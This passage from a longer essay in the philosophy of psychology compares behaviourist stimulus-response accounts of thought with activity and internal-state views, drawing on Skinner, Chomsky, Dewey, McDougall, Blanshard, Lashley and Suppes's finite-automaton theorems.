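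Skinner was more demanding about accounts of self-reward. He saw that they have to explain why people don't simply take the reward before earning it. If the nurse promises herself a coffee when she finishes the list, for example, she could have the coffee now.

### Thinking without paper

The nurse could also have gone through her reasons in her head. Skinner started with cases where people change something outside themselves, because those cases are simpler, but he said his account would be incomplete without private events. By these he meant events inside a person's skin, which only that person can observe directly. He didn't think they were made of anything special. An inflamed tooth is a stimulus much as a hot stove is, except that only one person can feel it.

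This privacy makes it hard to learn words for inner events. Adults teach a child "red" by showing her red things, but they can't feel her toothache, so they have to rely on signs such as the way she holds her jaw. Skinner concluded that people describe their inner lives rather unreliably, even to themselves. He suggested that a man who says "I was on the point of going home" may be describing the circumstances that usually make him leave. The man could instead be reporting some faint beginning of the act, but it is hard to see how anyone could go home covertly.

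Silent speech is easier to understand, because talking requires no equipment and a speaker can be his own audience. Skinner ends the main argument of *Verbal Behavior* (1957) with a chapter on thinking, where he says that what people have traditionally called thinking is largely the behaviour of a speaker towards himself as listener, especially when nobody else can observe it. A speaker is an unusually good listener to himself because, as Skinner points out, the listener has the same language and the same past as the speaker and is ready for each remark at just the right moment.

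Skinner explains evaluative thought as editing, in which people examine a response for its effect on themselves or on a likely listener, then either reject it or release it. He says speakers can do this only if they react to their own words as a listener would. On this account, when the shopper adds up his vegetables and gets £300, he says the figure silently, reacts to it as he would if the cashier had said it, and starts adding again. The account is attractive partly because people do get a lot of practice at correcting one another.

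Skinner noticed that people often change a word too quickly to have reviewed even a silent version of it. He therefore supposed that producing a response generates enough stimulation for a person to reject it before it takes its final form. The stimulus would then come from a word that the speaker has not yet said even to himself. Skinner admitted that the subject was difficult because this stimulation is private.

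If speakers edit their remarks according to past consequences, it is also hard to distinguish what is false from what is unwelcome. A shopper may hold back a remark about the bill because it is wrong or because it would offend the cashier, and either kind of remark could have got him into trouble before. Much the same difficulty arose with Lashley's imaginary machine and Driesch.

Skinner's reply to Blanshard makes his account of editing harder to follow. He said that Newton knew about things he had almost written, and things he had written and then revoked, but that the ideas Newton didn't quite express did not cause the ones he did. But in Skinner's account of editing, stimulation from an unfinished response makes the speaker drop it and say something else. Skinner probably meant that the causes worth looking for lie further back, in the environment. Blanshard answered that the chugs of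 a car's engine also have earlier causes, but nobody can remove the engine for that reason. He was right. If a silent "£300" made the shopper add up again, it belongs in the explanation, even if his schooling explains both the mistake and the correction.

### Chomsky's review

Noam Chomsky, then a young linguist, attacked the whole approach in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959). He later said he had picked Skinner's book because it was the most careful presentation of behaviourist ideas about higher mental processes. Chomsky accepted the aim of explaining what people say from the stimuli they have met. Without independent evidence about the brain, he said, anyone studying the causes of behaviour has only the record of inputs and outputs. But he disputed Skinner's claim that the connection between input and output is simple, that the speaker contributes almost nothing to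 it, and that a few concepts from the animal laboratory are enough to describe it.

Chomsky's best-known example is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner explains that subtle properties of the painting control this response. Chomsky asked what Skinner would say if the person had said "Tilted", "Hanging too low", "Clashes with the wallpaper" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could only say that some other property of the painting was in control. In the same way, redness controls the response "red" to a red chair, and what Chomsky called "chairness" controls the response "chair". Since there is a property for every description, a Skinnerian can always name a stimulus, but only after the person has spoken. As Chomsky put it, "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response." He concluded that such stimuli no longer belong to the outside world and have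 been "driven back into the organism". Saying that Dutchness controlled the response would then be a roundabout way of saying that the painting struck the person as Dutch.

In some of Skinner's examples, the stimulus is absent when the person speaks. He described an envoy who reports on a foreign country after coming home as being under "remote stimulus control". He also treated a proper name as a response under the control of the person or thing it names. Chomsky remarked that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" but had never been stimulated by the man or the city.

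Chomsky found the same fault in the theory's other variables. In the laboratory, deprivation means hours without food. But if someone says "Pass the salt", the theorist has to infer from the request alone that he was deprived of salt. At any moment a person has gone without countless things. Skinner used "reinforcement" just as loosely. He said a writer's behaviour could be reinforced by readers centuries later, and Chomsky thought that in such cases "reinforced by" meant little more than "wants" or "likes".

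Strength is another term that changes its meaning outside the laboratory. For a rat, it is the rate of lever-pressing after the food has stopped. For speech, Skinner's signs of strength include speed, energy and repetition. But a guest who looks at a prized painting in silence and then murmurs "Beautiful" may please the owner at least as much as one who shouts it several times. Chomsky was sometimes unfair. He suggested that on Skinner's account nobody could respond properly to "Your money or your life" without having been killed before, though experience of smaller threats would surely be enough. His general complaint still holds. If Skinner's terms keep their laboratory meanings, they cover very little of what people say, and if they don't, they are no more scientific than the ordinary words they replace.

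One of Chomsky's points bears directly on evaluative thought. Skinner explained the "all" in "All swans are white" as equivalent to "always it is possible to say". Chomsky answered that it is just as possible to say that swans are green. Skinner needs to say that "X is white" is true of every swan, but his system has no place for "true". An account of the shopper's thinking needs that word too, because he is trying to find out what the vegetables cost, even if his sense of how a listener would react to "£300" may often lead him to the right answer.

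### Naming the stimulus beforehand

Chomsky's argument gives a fairly simple test for a stimulus-response explanation. Before the response occurs, the theorist must be able to identify the stimulus and say which response it will make more likely. She doesn't have to predict every word.

In Skinner's animal experiments, an experimenter who has rewarded a pigeon for pecking a red disk can predict that it will also peck a yellow one, though less rapidly. Someone could study responses to paintings in a similar way, by teaching students to sort paintings into Dutch and Italian, then showing them new ones with altered light or clothes to see when they stop saying "Dutch". The claim that certain properties of a painting control the response would then have some content, but it has almost none when a theorist makes it only after hearing what a visitor says.

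The nurse's list partly passes the test. Anyone can read it before she picks up the phone, and a friend could cross out the night shifts to see whether she hesitates. But the theory gave no way to predict that she would write the night shifts down. Editing a word before saying it even to oneself fails the test, unless someone finds a way to record the stimulation that supposedly causes the edit.

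Skinner used this test himself, though selectively. He complained to Blanshard that theorists recognise the "total stimulating situation" only after the fact, which is very close to the complaint Chomsky had made about Skinner eight years earlier.

In 1967 Chomsky wrote that he knew of no attempt to answer his criticisms. The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale published an answer three years later, in *On Chomsky's Review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*. He read Skinner's book as a hypothesis that principles established in the laboratory also cover speech, and argued that a hypothesis isn't empty just because nobody has tested it yet. He also complained that much of the review was aimed at other behaviourists. This is partly true, since Chomsky spent several paragraphs on whether animals can learn without reducing a drive such as hunger, even though he noted in passing that Skinner rejected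 the drive-reduction theory.

MacCorquodale's most useful point was that several variables act at once. Skinner meant the remark to depend on the painting and also on who is listening, what they have just asked and how listeners have responded to such remarks before. If the host asks "Which school is it?", the visitor is much more likely to say "Dutch" than "Tilted". The host's question is an outer stimulus that anyone can specify before she answers, so Skinner doesn't have to invent a new property of the painting for every possible reply.

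MacCorquodale's reply works for answers to questions and other situations where the circumstances limit what people are likely to say. It works much less well when nobody has asked anything and the visitor mentions the camping trip. A theorist who can appeal to the painting, the company and her whole past has more ways to fit the theory to her remark after she has made it. To predict the remark, he would need to know how strongly each of these was acting on her before she spoke. Nobody had measured that for an ordinary conversation, and Hull hadn't measured the strengths in a train of thought either. MacCorquodale showed that Skinner's theory might be true of thinking, but not that it explained why anyone had a particular thought.

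Chomsky's proposal has to meet the same standard. He suggested that speakers can recognise and understand new sentences because they have internalised a grammar. A grammar inferred from one sentence explains nothing about that sentence, but it can predict which new strings of words speakers will accept. English speakers accept "friendly young dogs seem harmless" and reject "furiously sleep ideas green colorless", although, as Chomsky pointed out, both have the same grammatical frame in Skinner's sense. He also made clear that a grammar is not an account of what people actually say. It can show that "Remember our camping trip last summer?" is good English, but it cannot predict that the visitor will say it when she sees the painting.

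## The case for a directing and evaluating activity

People who hold the activity view would say that Skinner and Chomsky both left out the part played by the visitor who mentioned the camping trip. On their view, she was already thinking about something when she saw the painting, and she selected from it what suited her.

The activity view has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, what a thinker is already doing determines which events act on her as stimuli and how she responds to them. In the strong form, prior events do not fully cause her thinking. Evidence for the weak form does not establish the strong one, because the weak form could be true even if prior events fully caused every thought.

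### Dewey's candle

The American philosopher John Dewey attacked the stimulus-response scheme in 1896, seventeen years before Watson's first behaviourist paper. In *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* he started from a standard example of the time, in which the light of a candle makes a child reach for the flame and the burn makes him pull his hand back.

Dewey thought this account started in the wrong place. The child is already looking before he has a sensation of light, and the movements of his head and eyes affect what he sees. His eyes keep guiding his hand as he reaches, and if they wander, his arm wanders too. The burn then changes what he sees, because the candle is now a light that hurts. Dewey concluded that behaviour is a circuit, in which movements determine stimuli as much as stimuli determine movements.

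Dewey made a similar point about the reaction to a loud noise, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin had divided into the sound, the attention it attracts and the flight that follows. Dewey objected that this division ignores what the person was doing beforehand. The same noise is a different experience for someone reading a book, hunting or keeping watch alone in the dark. A man who runs away also keeps listening, because he is running to get rid of the sound.

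Dewey's most useful case is a child who has had mixed experiences with bright lights. Some were fun to play with, some led to food and some burned him. Now he sees another and hesitates, because he can't decide whether to reach for it until he knows what sort of light it is. The hesitation makes him look harder for the feature that will settle the question. Watson's colleague did much the same with the strange pan.

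A behaviourist can reply that the noise is the same in all of Dewey's cases, since a microphone would record no difference, and that the listener's state differs because of earlier events. For example, someone may have told the watchman about a burglary. This is a good reply, and Dewey left room for it by limiting his claim to the sound as a person hears it. But the behaviourist now has to know what the listener was doing before predicting how the listener will respond to the noise, which is all that the weak form of the activity view claims.

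Dewey did not support the strong form. He complained that the reflex arc turned behaviour into "a series of jerks", which theorists had to explain one by one as the result of either outside pressure or an unaccountable change in the soul, and he rejected both explanations.

### Thurstone's coal-wagon

In *The Nature of Intelligence* (1924), the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone expressed a similar idea as a formula. Psychologists usually explained behaviour in the order stimulus, person, behaviour, but Thurstone proposed the order person, stimulus, behaviour. In his view, the person wants something, and the surroundings determine how he goes about getting it.

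He described a man walking to his office in the morning. The man dodges a coal-wagon that blocks the pavement, and when he sees his office door he goes in. He passes most of the signs, shops and people without noticing them, because they have nothing to do with his purpose. This is a fair description of selective thought, and it suggests an answer to the question Tolman left open when he said only some stimuli are "allowed in".

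Thurstone conceded that the old formula fits the facts too. The man sees the wagon and then dodges it, which is a stimulus followed by a response. Thurstone preferred his own order because he thought it explained complicated conduct better.

A man who jumps aside when he hears a motor horn behind him was a harder case for Thurstone, because the man has no purpose of jumping until he hears it. Thurstone answered that a living person is always ready to protect himself, and that the horn only determines how he does so at that moment. This defence is weak because, if a permanent readiness to stay alive counts as the purpose behind a jump, one can find a purpose behind any reflex, and nothing could count against the formula. Chomsky made the same objection to Skinner's use of stimuli.

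Thurstone's example of insults is better because it can be tested. Someone who has lately felt insecure about his job or his health may lose his temper at a trivial remark that he would otherwise ignore. An experimenter could first find out how secure people feel, then make the same remark to all of them and see whether the insecure ones react more strongly.

A behaviourist would add that past events made those people insecure. Thurstone did not dispute this. He called his proposal a shift of emphasis and accepted that a person's impulses have a history that goes back to past stimuli. He left that history to biologists because he saw that arguments about whether the impulse or the stimulus came first could go in circles.

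Whether the purpose or the stimulus comes first depends largely on where the story starts. The man's purpose comes before the wagon if the story starts when he sets out for work, but a stimulus comes first again if it starts with his alarm clock. Wherever it starts, the wagon alone doesn't explain why he dodged, because a boy hoping to steal some coal would have walked towards it.

### Six and two

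The man and the boy differ in many ways besides their purposes. To find out what a purpose does, an experimenter has to change the purpose and keep the person and the stimulus the same. Henry Watt and Narziss Ach did this at the University of Würzburg, and both published their results in 1905. Watt showed people a printed word and asked for a particular kind of reply, such as a larger class that the thing belonged to or one of its parts. Ach used pairs of digits. When shown 6 and 2, the same person says "eight" if the task is to add and "four" if it is to subtract.

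If the digits 6 and 2 produced the answer by themselves, the person would always give the answer most strongly linked to them, whatever the instruction. Some effect of the instruction must therefore still be active when the card appears. Watt called this effect the task, Ach called it a determining tendency, and English-speaking psychologists came to call it a set. The word "add" does not tend to evoke "eight" any more than "eleven" or "fifteen", but it determines which of the answers linked to 6 and 2 the person gives.

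The participants reported thinking about the task mainly before the stimulus appeared. Once it appeared, the right kind of answer usually came to them without any sense of applying an instruction. Ach also gave instructions to people under hypnosis. After waking, they would respond to the digits with the sum or the difference, as instructed, without being able to say why. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that thinkers feel themselves doing the directing, since the task directed the answers without anyone noticing.

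The instruction was itself a stimulus. The experimenter told the person to add, and "eight" is a response to that instruction and the digits together. The Würzburg experiments therefore can't support the strong form, and they are good evidence that a purpose can have an ordinary cause.

This reply is incomplete because the instruction ends before the card appears, so something in the person has to persist and then apply to whatever digits turn up. The participants' reports give little support to one possible behaviourist explanation, that they silently repeat "add". People also set themselves tasks, as the woman at home at 8:10 did when she worked out whether she could catch her train. Her past may well explain why she did this, but a theorist who says so is inferring the earlier stimulus from the thought it is meant to explain.

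### McDougall's signs of purpose

In *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, William McDougall complained that his American colleagues had adopted the word "set" without admitting that a set is always a set towards an end.

McDougall had already made the case for purpose against Watson in a debate at the Psychological Club in Washington in February 1924. In *Fundamentals of Psychology*, McDougall (1929) asked the audience to imagine Watson sticking a pin into McDougall's finger. The hand jerks away. Watson tries it on a thousand babies, men and monkeys, gets the same result each time and announces a law. Then he tries McDougall again, and this time the hand stays still and McDougall smiles at him. It would be natural to ask McDougall why, but McDougall argued that Watson's principles allowed Watson only to record the movements of McDougall's speech organs, not to ask whether what he said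 was true.

Watson could have pointed out that different events preceded the second pinprick, because by then McDougall had an audience and was trying to win a debate. But Watson would again have conceded the weak form, because the effect of the pin depended on what McDougall was trying to do.

Another of McDougall's examples is less persuasive. He describes a concert at which a man on a platform scrapes catgut with horsehair while a thousand people sit in silence, then burst into frantic activity when the scraping stops. He said that a behaviourist, who knows nothing of pleasure or gratitude, could search for centuries without explaining this. But people learn to clap when the music stops, and they clap even after dull concerts.

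The later essay, which became a chapter of *An Introduction to Social Psychology*, lists McDougall's signs of goal-seeking. The organism puts its energy into activity that brings it nearer to its goal, guided by some awareness, however vague, of the situation and the goal. The activity tends to continue until the organism reaches the goal, and then stops. The organism finds progress pleasant and failure unpleasant.

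Some of these signs are easy to build into a machine. A guided missile turns when its target turns, keeps going until it hits, and then stops. Hull meant his anticipatory goal response to produce persistence and stopping in a rat. The remaining signs are awareness and pleasure, which a missile presumably lacks. McDougall would need to show that awareness guides behaviour in a way that no mechanism could, but he mostly asserted this.

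In *The Freudian Wish and its Place in Ethics* (1915), the American psychologist Edwin Holt suggested how a mechanist might account for awareness. He argued that when reflexes combine into more complicated processes, something new appears, which he called "specific response or behavior" and took to be the birth of awareness. If Holt was right, purposes could be real and still consist of reflexes. McDougall was especially sceptical that purely mechanical events could combine to produce purposive ones, but neither man had demonstrated his view.

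McDougall also told his Washington audience that if earlier events strictly determine everything, working for peace is futile, because war will come or not come whatever anyone does. This is a bad argument, because a treaty that prevents a war makes a difference even if earlier events led people to write it. In the later essay, McDougall is more careful and says that acts of foresight have causes of their own, and that a person's valuations are rooted in his own past and that of the human race. A person acts towards a future goal because he now foresees it and wants it, not because the goal acts on him from the future.

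### Reaching a conclusion because it follows

A person can pursue a goal persistently and still reason badly. Brand Blanshard, who had debated Skinner, was more interested in what happens when someone reasons well, and he made two arguments about this in *The Limits of Naturalism* (1970).

The first is that if a belief is a movement of the lips or some other part of the body, it can't be true or false, because no movement is truer than another. When the shopper silently says "£300", nothing about his tongue is mistaken. A behaviourist can reply that ink isn't true or false either, yet people write true sentences in it, because truth depends on how people use the marks or movements. Blanshard would answer that using them means conveying conscious meanings. The behaviourist therefore needs an account of meaning, but Blanshard did not show that behaviourists couldn't give one.

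The second argument concerns inference. Blanshard aimed it at epiphenomenalism, the view that events in the brain cause thoughts and that thoughts cause nothing, but it also applies to chains of responses. Someone thinks that either a group killed President Kennedy or Oswald was the assassin, and also that no group was involved. It then occurs to her that Oswald was the assassin. Blanshard held that she thinks of this, and not of cherry trees in May, because her premises entail it. He agreed that other things help, such as good health and perhaps a cup of coffee, but thought that any explanation without the entailment misses the main point.

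If her thinking were just a chain of responses, "no group" would evoke "Oswald" because something in her past had connected them, whether or not the conclusion followed logically. Lashley's imaginary machine had the same defect.

Some of Blanshard's critics said that the event of seeing that a conclusion follows causes the thought of that conclusion. Blanshard replied that this is circular, because nobody can see that a conclusion follows without already having it in mind. He therefore held that the entailment itself, which is timeless, helps to cause the thought. He admitted that this was metaphysics and saw nothing wrong with that.

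But entailment explains less than he supposed. The same premises entail that either Oswald was the assassin or the moon is made of cheese, and hardly anyone would think of that. People also draw conclusions that don't follow, which entailment can't explain. They know that rain makes the street wet, see a wet street and conclude that it has rained, though someone may have been washing a car. Something about the thinker has to explain why she draws some conclusions and not others, including the invalid ones, and it could explain the valid ones too.

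### Can a causal process follow a standard?

A shop till is a simple case of a process that keeps to a standard. When the cashier enters £12 and £5, the till shows £17. Its circuits produce the figure, and arithmetic exerts no force on them. The figure is correct because the makers arranged the circuits to show the correct total for any amounts. If the second item had cost £6, the till would have shown £18.

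A person could have a similar disposition. Whenever she accepts "either A or B" and then "not A", she tends to think B, whatever A and B are. She doesn't have to see beforehand that B follows, so Blanshard's circle doesn't arise. Logic explains why her conclusion is correct, and her disposition explains why she reached it. She may have this disposition rather than a worse one because other people have corrected her for years. Unlike a conditioned link between "no group" and "Oswald", the disposition also works for sentences that are new to her. This leaves open whether conditioning could produce it.

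Something can still fit a standard without following it. A falling stone fits the law of gravity, but it can't make a mistake and correct it. The shopper corrected a mistake when he rejected his total of £300. An engineer could build a similar check into the till by adding a second circuit that sums the prices in reverse order and blocks the sale if the totals differ. A causal process can therefore check a result as well as produce one.

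A harder objection is that a till showing £16 for £12 and £5 is faulty only because its makers wanted it to add. Without them, it could equally be described as doing some other task correctly. The shopper has no designer, so we can't use a designer's plans to work out what he is supposed to be doing. But we can look at what makes him change his mind. If he drops the figure when he sees an accurate receipt but keeps it when the cashier merely frowns, he is responding to whether it is false, not to whether it is unwelcome. Skinner's account of editing did not make that distinction, but the difference is causal and testable.

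Blanshard might object that the shopper changes his mind because the receipt proves him wrong, and that this is a reason, not a cause. But a reason that someone grasps can also be a cause, and if this one isn't, it is hard to see how it changed the shopper's mind. Blanshard therefore has a good argument against any theory in which thoughts follow one another regardless of whether one supports the next, but it doesn't show that evaluation has no cause.

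### Speech without a fixed stimulus

The strong form needs an argument that causes could not be enough, and the best-known is René Descartes's. In 1637 he wrote that a machine might utter words when something acted on its organs, but could never arrange words in varied ways to answer whatever people said to it, as even the least intelligent people can. He took this ability as a sign of a mind. His follower Géraud de Cordemoy added that a speaker's words need not have a fixed connection to his surroundings or his own state.

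*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* defends Chomsky's version of the argument, mainly to contrast people with language models. In this version, ordinary speech has no fixed stimulus and unlimited range, yet it is appropriate to the situation. The lack of a fixed stimulus suggests that nothing determines what people say, and the appropriateness shows that they aren't talking at random. Chomsky concludes that people are incited and inclined to speak as they do, but not compelled. For example, the visitor's host could never have predicted that she would mention the camping trip, but he may understand at once why she did.

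The usual reply is that speech is merely complicated, and that being unpredictable doesn't make it free, any more than it makes a leaf free on a windy day. The philosopher Georges Rey holds that human behaviour may be just as "compelled" as a machine's motions. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* answers that this assumes what it needs to prove, and that complexity doesn't explain why people's remarks suit the occasion.

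A defender of the strong form has to show that there are no sufficient causes, and an unpredicted remark doesn't show that. Nobody has traced the causes of the camping remark, though, so a determinist is extrapolating from simpler cases. The paper notes that Chomsky treats "stimulus-free" and "uncaused" as meaning the same thing. But failing to find a stimulus in the room rules out only one kind of cause. The passenger on the bus answered the police because of a car he had seen the day before, and the visitor may have spoken because of a memory.

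The appropriateness of speech also counts against the strong form. If the host had just said that his mother was seriously ill, the visitor would probably not have mentioned the camping trip. Her remarks suit the conversation because they depend on what she sees and hears, as one would expect if those things causally influence her. If her remarks had no such causes, they could suit the conversation only by chance, and they would not keep doing so for a whole evening.

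A supporter could point to the word "inclined" and say that causes make a remark more likely without making it certain. This may be true, but Skinner said much the same about the light and the rat's lever. Adding chance doesn't help either. McDougall hoped that psychologists would claim "the indeterminate and creative element in nature" as their subject, but he never explained how indeterminacy would help anyone think well. A referee whose verdict depended partly on a random event in her brain would have less control over it than one whose verdict depended entirely on her reading of the paper.

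Descartes also wrongly concluded that no machine could produce an unlimited variety of sentences, because the mechanics of his day offered no way for a finite body to do it. In the 1930s Alan Turing helped to show how a finite device could, in principle, generate results without limit, and linguists built on such work when they described grammar as a computational system. *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* accepts this and argues that the remaining mystery is how people use the system to say something fitting. Nobody has a full account of that, but as Descartes's mistake shows, this doesn't mean that no mechanism could do it.

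The activity view is much more plausible without the strong form, and it still conflicts with Watson's account. What the visitor says in response to the painting depends on what she was already thinking about and what she wanted from the conversation, and a list of the stimuli in the room would include neither. But if this activity has causes, its supporters have to explain what it consists of and how it works. The terms "purpose", "set" and "determining tendency" name the activity but don't explain how someone told to add gets from 6 and 2 to 8.

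## The case for internal states, and whether stimulus chains can match them

Supporters of the internal-state view agree with the activity view that people direct their thinking and judge its results, but they think that ordinary states of the thinker, with ordinary causes, account for both. On this view, when someone is told to add and given 6 and 2, the instruction puts the person into a certain state, and that state and the digits together produce the answer, 8. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* describes Fodor, an American philosopher and one of the view's best-known defenders, as trying to vindicate the core of everyday psychology "within a physicalist framework".

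### Fast fingers and slips of the tongue

Karl Lashley, who had once imagined a thinking machine made of reflexes, later produced some of the best arguments against stimulus chains. In *The problem of serial order in behavior*, Lashley (1951) pointed out that a musician's fingers can make sixteen strokes a second, or one about every sixty milliseconds. For a chain to work, the feel of one stroke would have to reach the brain and a command would have to get back to the hand in that time, which is too short for both. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* gives typing as another example.

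A behaviourist can answer by placing the chain inside the brain, where signals have less far to travel, as Hull was prepared to do. But Lashley also pointed out that "right" and "tire" use much the same mouth movements in opposite orders. A movement therefore has no fixed successor, so something else has to determine which movement comes next.

Some slips of the tongue are easier to explain if the speaker has the whole phrase ready before she begins and a separate process puts its parts in order. Someone who means to ask for a cup of coffee says "a cuff of coffee". The "f" comes from a word she hasn't reached yet, and in a simple chain nothing should have made it ready. Hull's drive stimulus could explain the early "f", since it can evoke a late response too soon. But then she should skip ahead, and instead she finishes the phrase with one sound out of place. Similarly, when someone says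 "queer old dean" for "dear old queen", two sounds swap places and everything between them stays where it was.

### A loop that stops when the job is done

A phrase or plan that is ready in advance still needs something to carry it out. Miller, Galanter and Pribram (1960), in *Plans and the Structure of Behavior*, took this problem more seriously than most critics of behaviourism. In the opening chapter, *Images and Plans*, they side with Tolman's idea of an inner map, but they accept Edwin Guthrie's complaint that Tolman left the rat "buried in thought", because knowing where the food is does not make the rat walk there. They also recall that Lashley teased the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler about the same gap between knowing and acting. Lashley told him about attending the opening of a magnificent steel bridge in Alaska, at the end of nine miles of road blasted along the cliffs, and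 walking across to find undergrowth and a couple of bear trails.

To fill the gap, Miller and his co-authors proposed replacing the reflex with the test-operate-test-exit loop as the basic unit of behaviour. Their standard example is hammering a nail. Suppose the nail sticks out by 20 millimetres and each blow drives it in by 8. The carpenter tests whether the head is flush with the wood. It isn't, so he strikes, and tests again at 12 millimetres. He strikes, tests at 4, strikes once more, finds the head flush and stops. If he misses, the next test leads to another blow. Striking is itself a loop, because he has to lift the hammer whenever it is down.

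The shopper who rejected a total of £300 fits the same pattern, because he tests each total, adds again if it fails and stops when one passes. How well this works depends on the standard he tests against, so if he had no idea what vegetables cost, he might accept £300.

But a behaviourist could explain the carpenter's hammering in terms of stimulus and response. The sight of a protruding nail evokes a blow, and the sight of a flush one evokes putting the hammer down. Both sights are outer stimuli that anyone can specify in advance. A loop needs more than outer stimuli only when its test depends on a fact that can't be observed in the surroundings.

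One of the small programs in Bower (1975), in *Cognitive Psychology*, has a test of this kind. To walk seven blocks north, you face north, set a count to zero and walk a block. After each block you add one to the count, and if it isn't yet seven, you cross the intersection and walk another. The seventh corner may look exactly like the third, so you have to keep count to know when to stop.

Bower uses a player piano to show that a program can work without anyone inside to read it. Metal fingers press against a roll of paper, and the holes in the roll cause the tune by determining which keys move. Bower also cautions that a program can describe a device that contains nothing like it. Someone could write a program that behaves just like a thermostat, although a thermostat has only a wire that expands. An internal-state theorist therefore has to show that a person's count is more like the holes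 in the roll than like the program that describes the thermostat.

### Odd or even

A count sounds like just the sort of thing that a chain of stimuli can't provide, but a chain can manage simple counts. Suppose someone reads out a string of 0s and 1s, and after each digit you have to say whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The digit alone doesn't determine the answer. For the string 1011 you should say "odd", "odd", "even", "odd", so the first 1 gets "odd" and the second gets "even". But you don't have to remember the whole string, because your last answer and the new digit are enough:

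| Your last answer | New digit | What you say |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even |
| Even | 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Even |

You start from "even", since zero is even. Each row is a stimulus-response pair in which the stimulus combines a digit with the sound of your last answer. These four pairs are enough for a string of any length. The sound of your last answer is a response-produced stimulus, and its existence doesn't have to be assumed, because everyone in the room can hear it.

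Patrick Suppes, a Stanford philosopher who also worked on mathematical theories of learning, uses a puzzle with the same structure in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Finite Automata* (1969). A rat in a maze comes to a black or a white card at each junction. If the card is black, the rat gets a reward for repeating its last turn, and if the card is white, for turning the other way. Suppes's colleagues disagreed about whether a rat could learn this. Phoebe Diebold and Ebbey Ebbesen trained two pigeons to respond like a device of this general kind for several hundred responses in a row, with an error rate well under one per cent. But they gave the birds an outside signal that stood for the previous response, so the birds had much less to remember.

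### Suppes's theorem

The parity device is a finite automaton, a device with a fixed, finite number of states. It starts in one of them and reads symbols one at a time from a finite alphabet. Its present state and the symbol it reads determine its next state, as in the table for the passenger on the bus. The automaton accepts the strings that leave it in a state that counts as "yes" and rejects the rest.

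Suppes proved that for any finite automaton that can reach all its states from its starting state, there is a stimulus-response model that comes to match it, state for state, as training continues without limit. His construction generalises the parity table. Each response represents a state, and the learner is conditioned to pairs of its last response and the new symbol. If conditioning applied to the symbols alone, the link from "1" would keep switching between "odd" and "even". With p states and m symbols, the learner has m × p pairs to learn, plus one stimulus that returns it to the start.

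The proof depends heavily on how the trainer behaves. Whatever response the learner gives, the trainer then reinforces the response that the automaton's table requires. A pair that has no link yet acquires the right one with some fixed probability, and it never acquires a wrong one because the trainer never reinforces a wrong response. The learner guesses until the pair has a link. Suppes assumed that every symbol has some chance of appearing on each trial and that the learner has some chance of guessing any response, so each unlinked pair eventually comes up and the learner acquires the link.

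One of Suppes's applications was column addition. To add 47 and 15, a child adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, then adds 4, 1 and the carried 1 to get 6. However long the numbers are, the automaton needs only two states, "carry" and "no carry". Suppes noted that most teachers make children say the carry aloud at first, which turns the state into something the child can hear.

The theorem also covers plans. Miller and Chomsky had formally described hierarchies of test-operate-test-exit loops, and Suppes argued that a finite automaton can represent any such hierarchy, so a stimulus-response model can match it. In principle, a creature with only conditioned links and active central stimuli inside it could work out a train time or reject a wrong sum. Suppes rightly complained that Chomsky's followers had often called this impossible without proving it. But each step of the creature's thinking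 has to produce a response that can act as the next stimulus.

### Thinking in silence

That condition fails if you listen to the whole string and answer only at the end. Suppose one person has heard 10 and another has heard 11, and neither has made any response that could act as a stimulus. If the next digit is 0 and the string then stops, the first should say "odd" and the second "even". The passenger on the bus was in a similar position after the blue car drove away.

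The philosopher R. J. Nelson made this kind of objection in *Behaviorism, finite automata, and stimulus response theory* (1975). He argued that an observer with a complete description of how certain automata work still could not predict what they will do without also knowing their entire history or having indirect evidence of their current state.

Suppes largely agreed. In *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism* (1975), he conceded that he had moved too quickly from states to outward responses, but thought the more serious limitation was the reliance on a trainer who corrects each step of the learner's thinking. Most teachers can't do this, because they can't observe those steps. He therefore described a second theorem, from work with his former student William Rottmayer, in which the learner hears only whether the final answer was right.

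In the parity task, the learner would now make a silent response to each digit, say "odd" or "even" at the end, and hear "correct" or "incorrect". After "correct", any step that had no link may acquire one to the response the learner happened to make, and after "incorrect", any link the learner used may dissolve. Suppes stated that such a learner can still learn to sort strings, or line drawings, as well as any given finite automaton. This result is weaker than the first theorem because only the answers have to match the automaton's, while the steps in between may differ.

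It also doesn't specify how long the learning takes. Someone who guesses parity is right half the time, so the feedback "correct" will often follow a series of bad steps and strengthen them. Suppes acknowledged this, saying that a satisfactory theory should predict roughly when a learner makes the last error, and that if its prediction was orders of magnitude too late for human beings, the theory needed more work.

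### Too many links?

Michael Arbib, who worked on automata and the brain, doubted that anyone would have time to learn the links. Suppes (1969) reports in *Stimulus-Response Theory of Automata and TOTE Hierarchies* that Arbib considered a plan with eight components, each with four states, which gives 4⁸, or 65,536, combinations. If each combination needs its own link for each symbol, even a two-symbol alphabet requires 131,072 links.

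Suppes called this sort of argument "negative dogma", since Arbib had not proved that any particular mental task needs so many states. Column addition needs only two, though it might seem to need many. Suppes added that a hundred tosses of a coin have 2¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes, yet anyone can toss a coin a hundred times. The addition example is a good one, but the coin example doesn't support his case, because a person tossing coins doesn't have to respond correctly to each possible series, whereas someone carrying out a plan may have to cope with a combination that has never come up before. If she can learn to handle the eight components separately, she has 32 states to learn instead of 65,536. A single list of links loses this advantage, and to keep it a behaviourist has to explain how conditioning divides the task into the right components.

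Arbib also worried that the senses would be overloaded if they had to carry continual updates on the plan as well as information about the outside world. Suppes replied that Arbib had given no detailed analysis showing this would be a problem. Arbib later explained that he had only been describing the mechanism behind the theorem, and that he didn't believe memory has to be fed back through the input.

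### Mirror-image strings

In *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (1951), the American mathematician Stephen Kleene described the limits of finite automata in terms of stimulus and response. He asked which patterns of events an automaton can respond to by entering a particular state, and he gave an example of a pattern that no finite automaton can represent.

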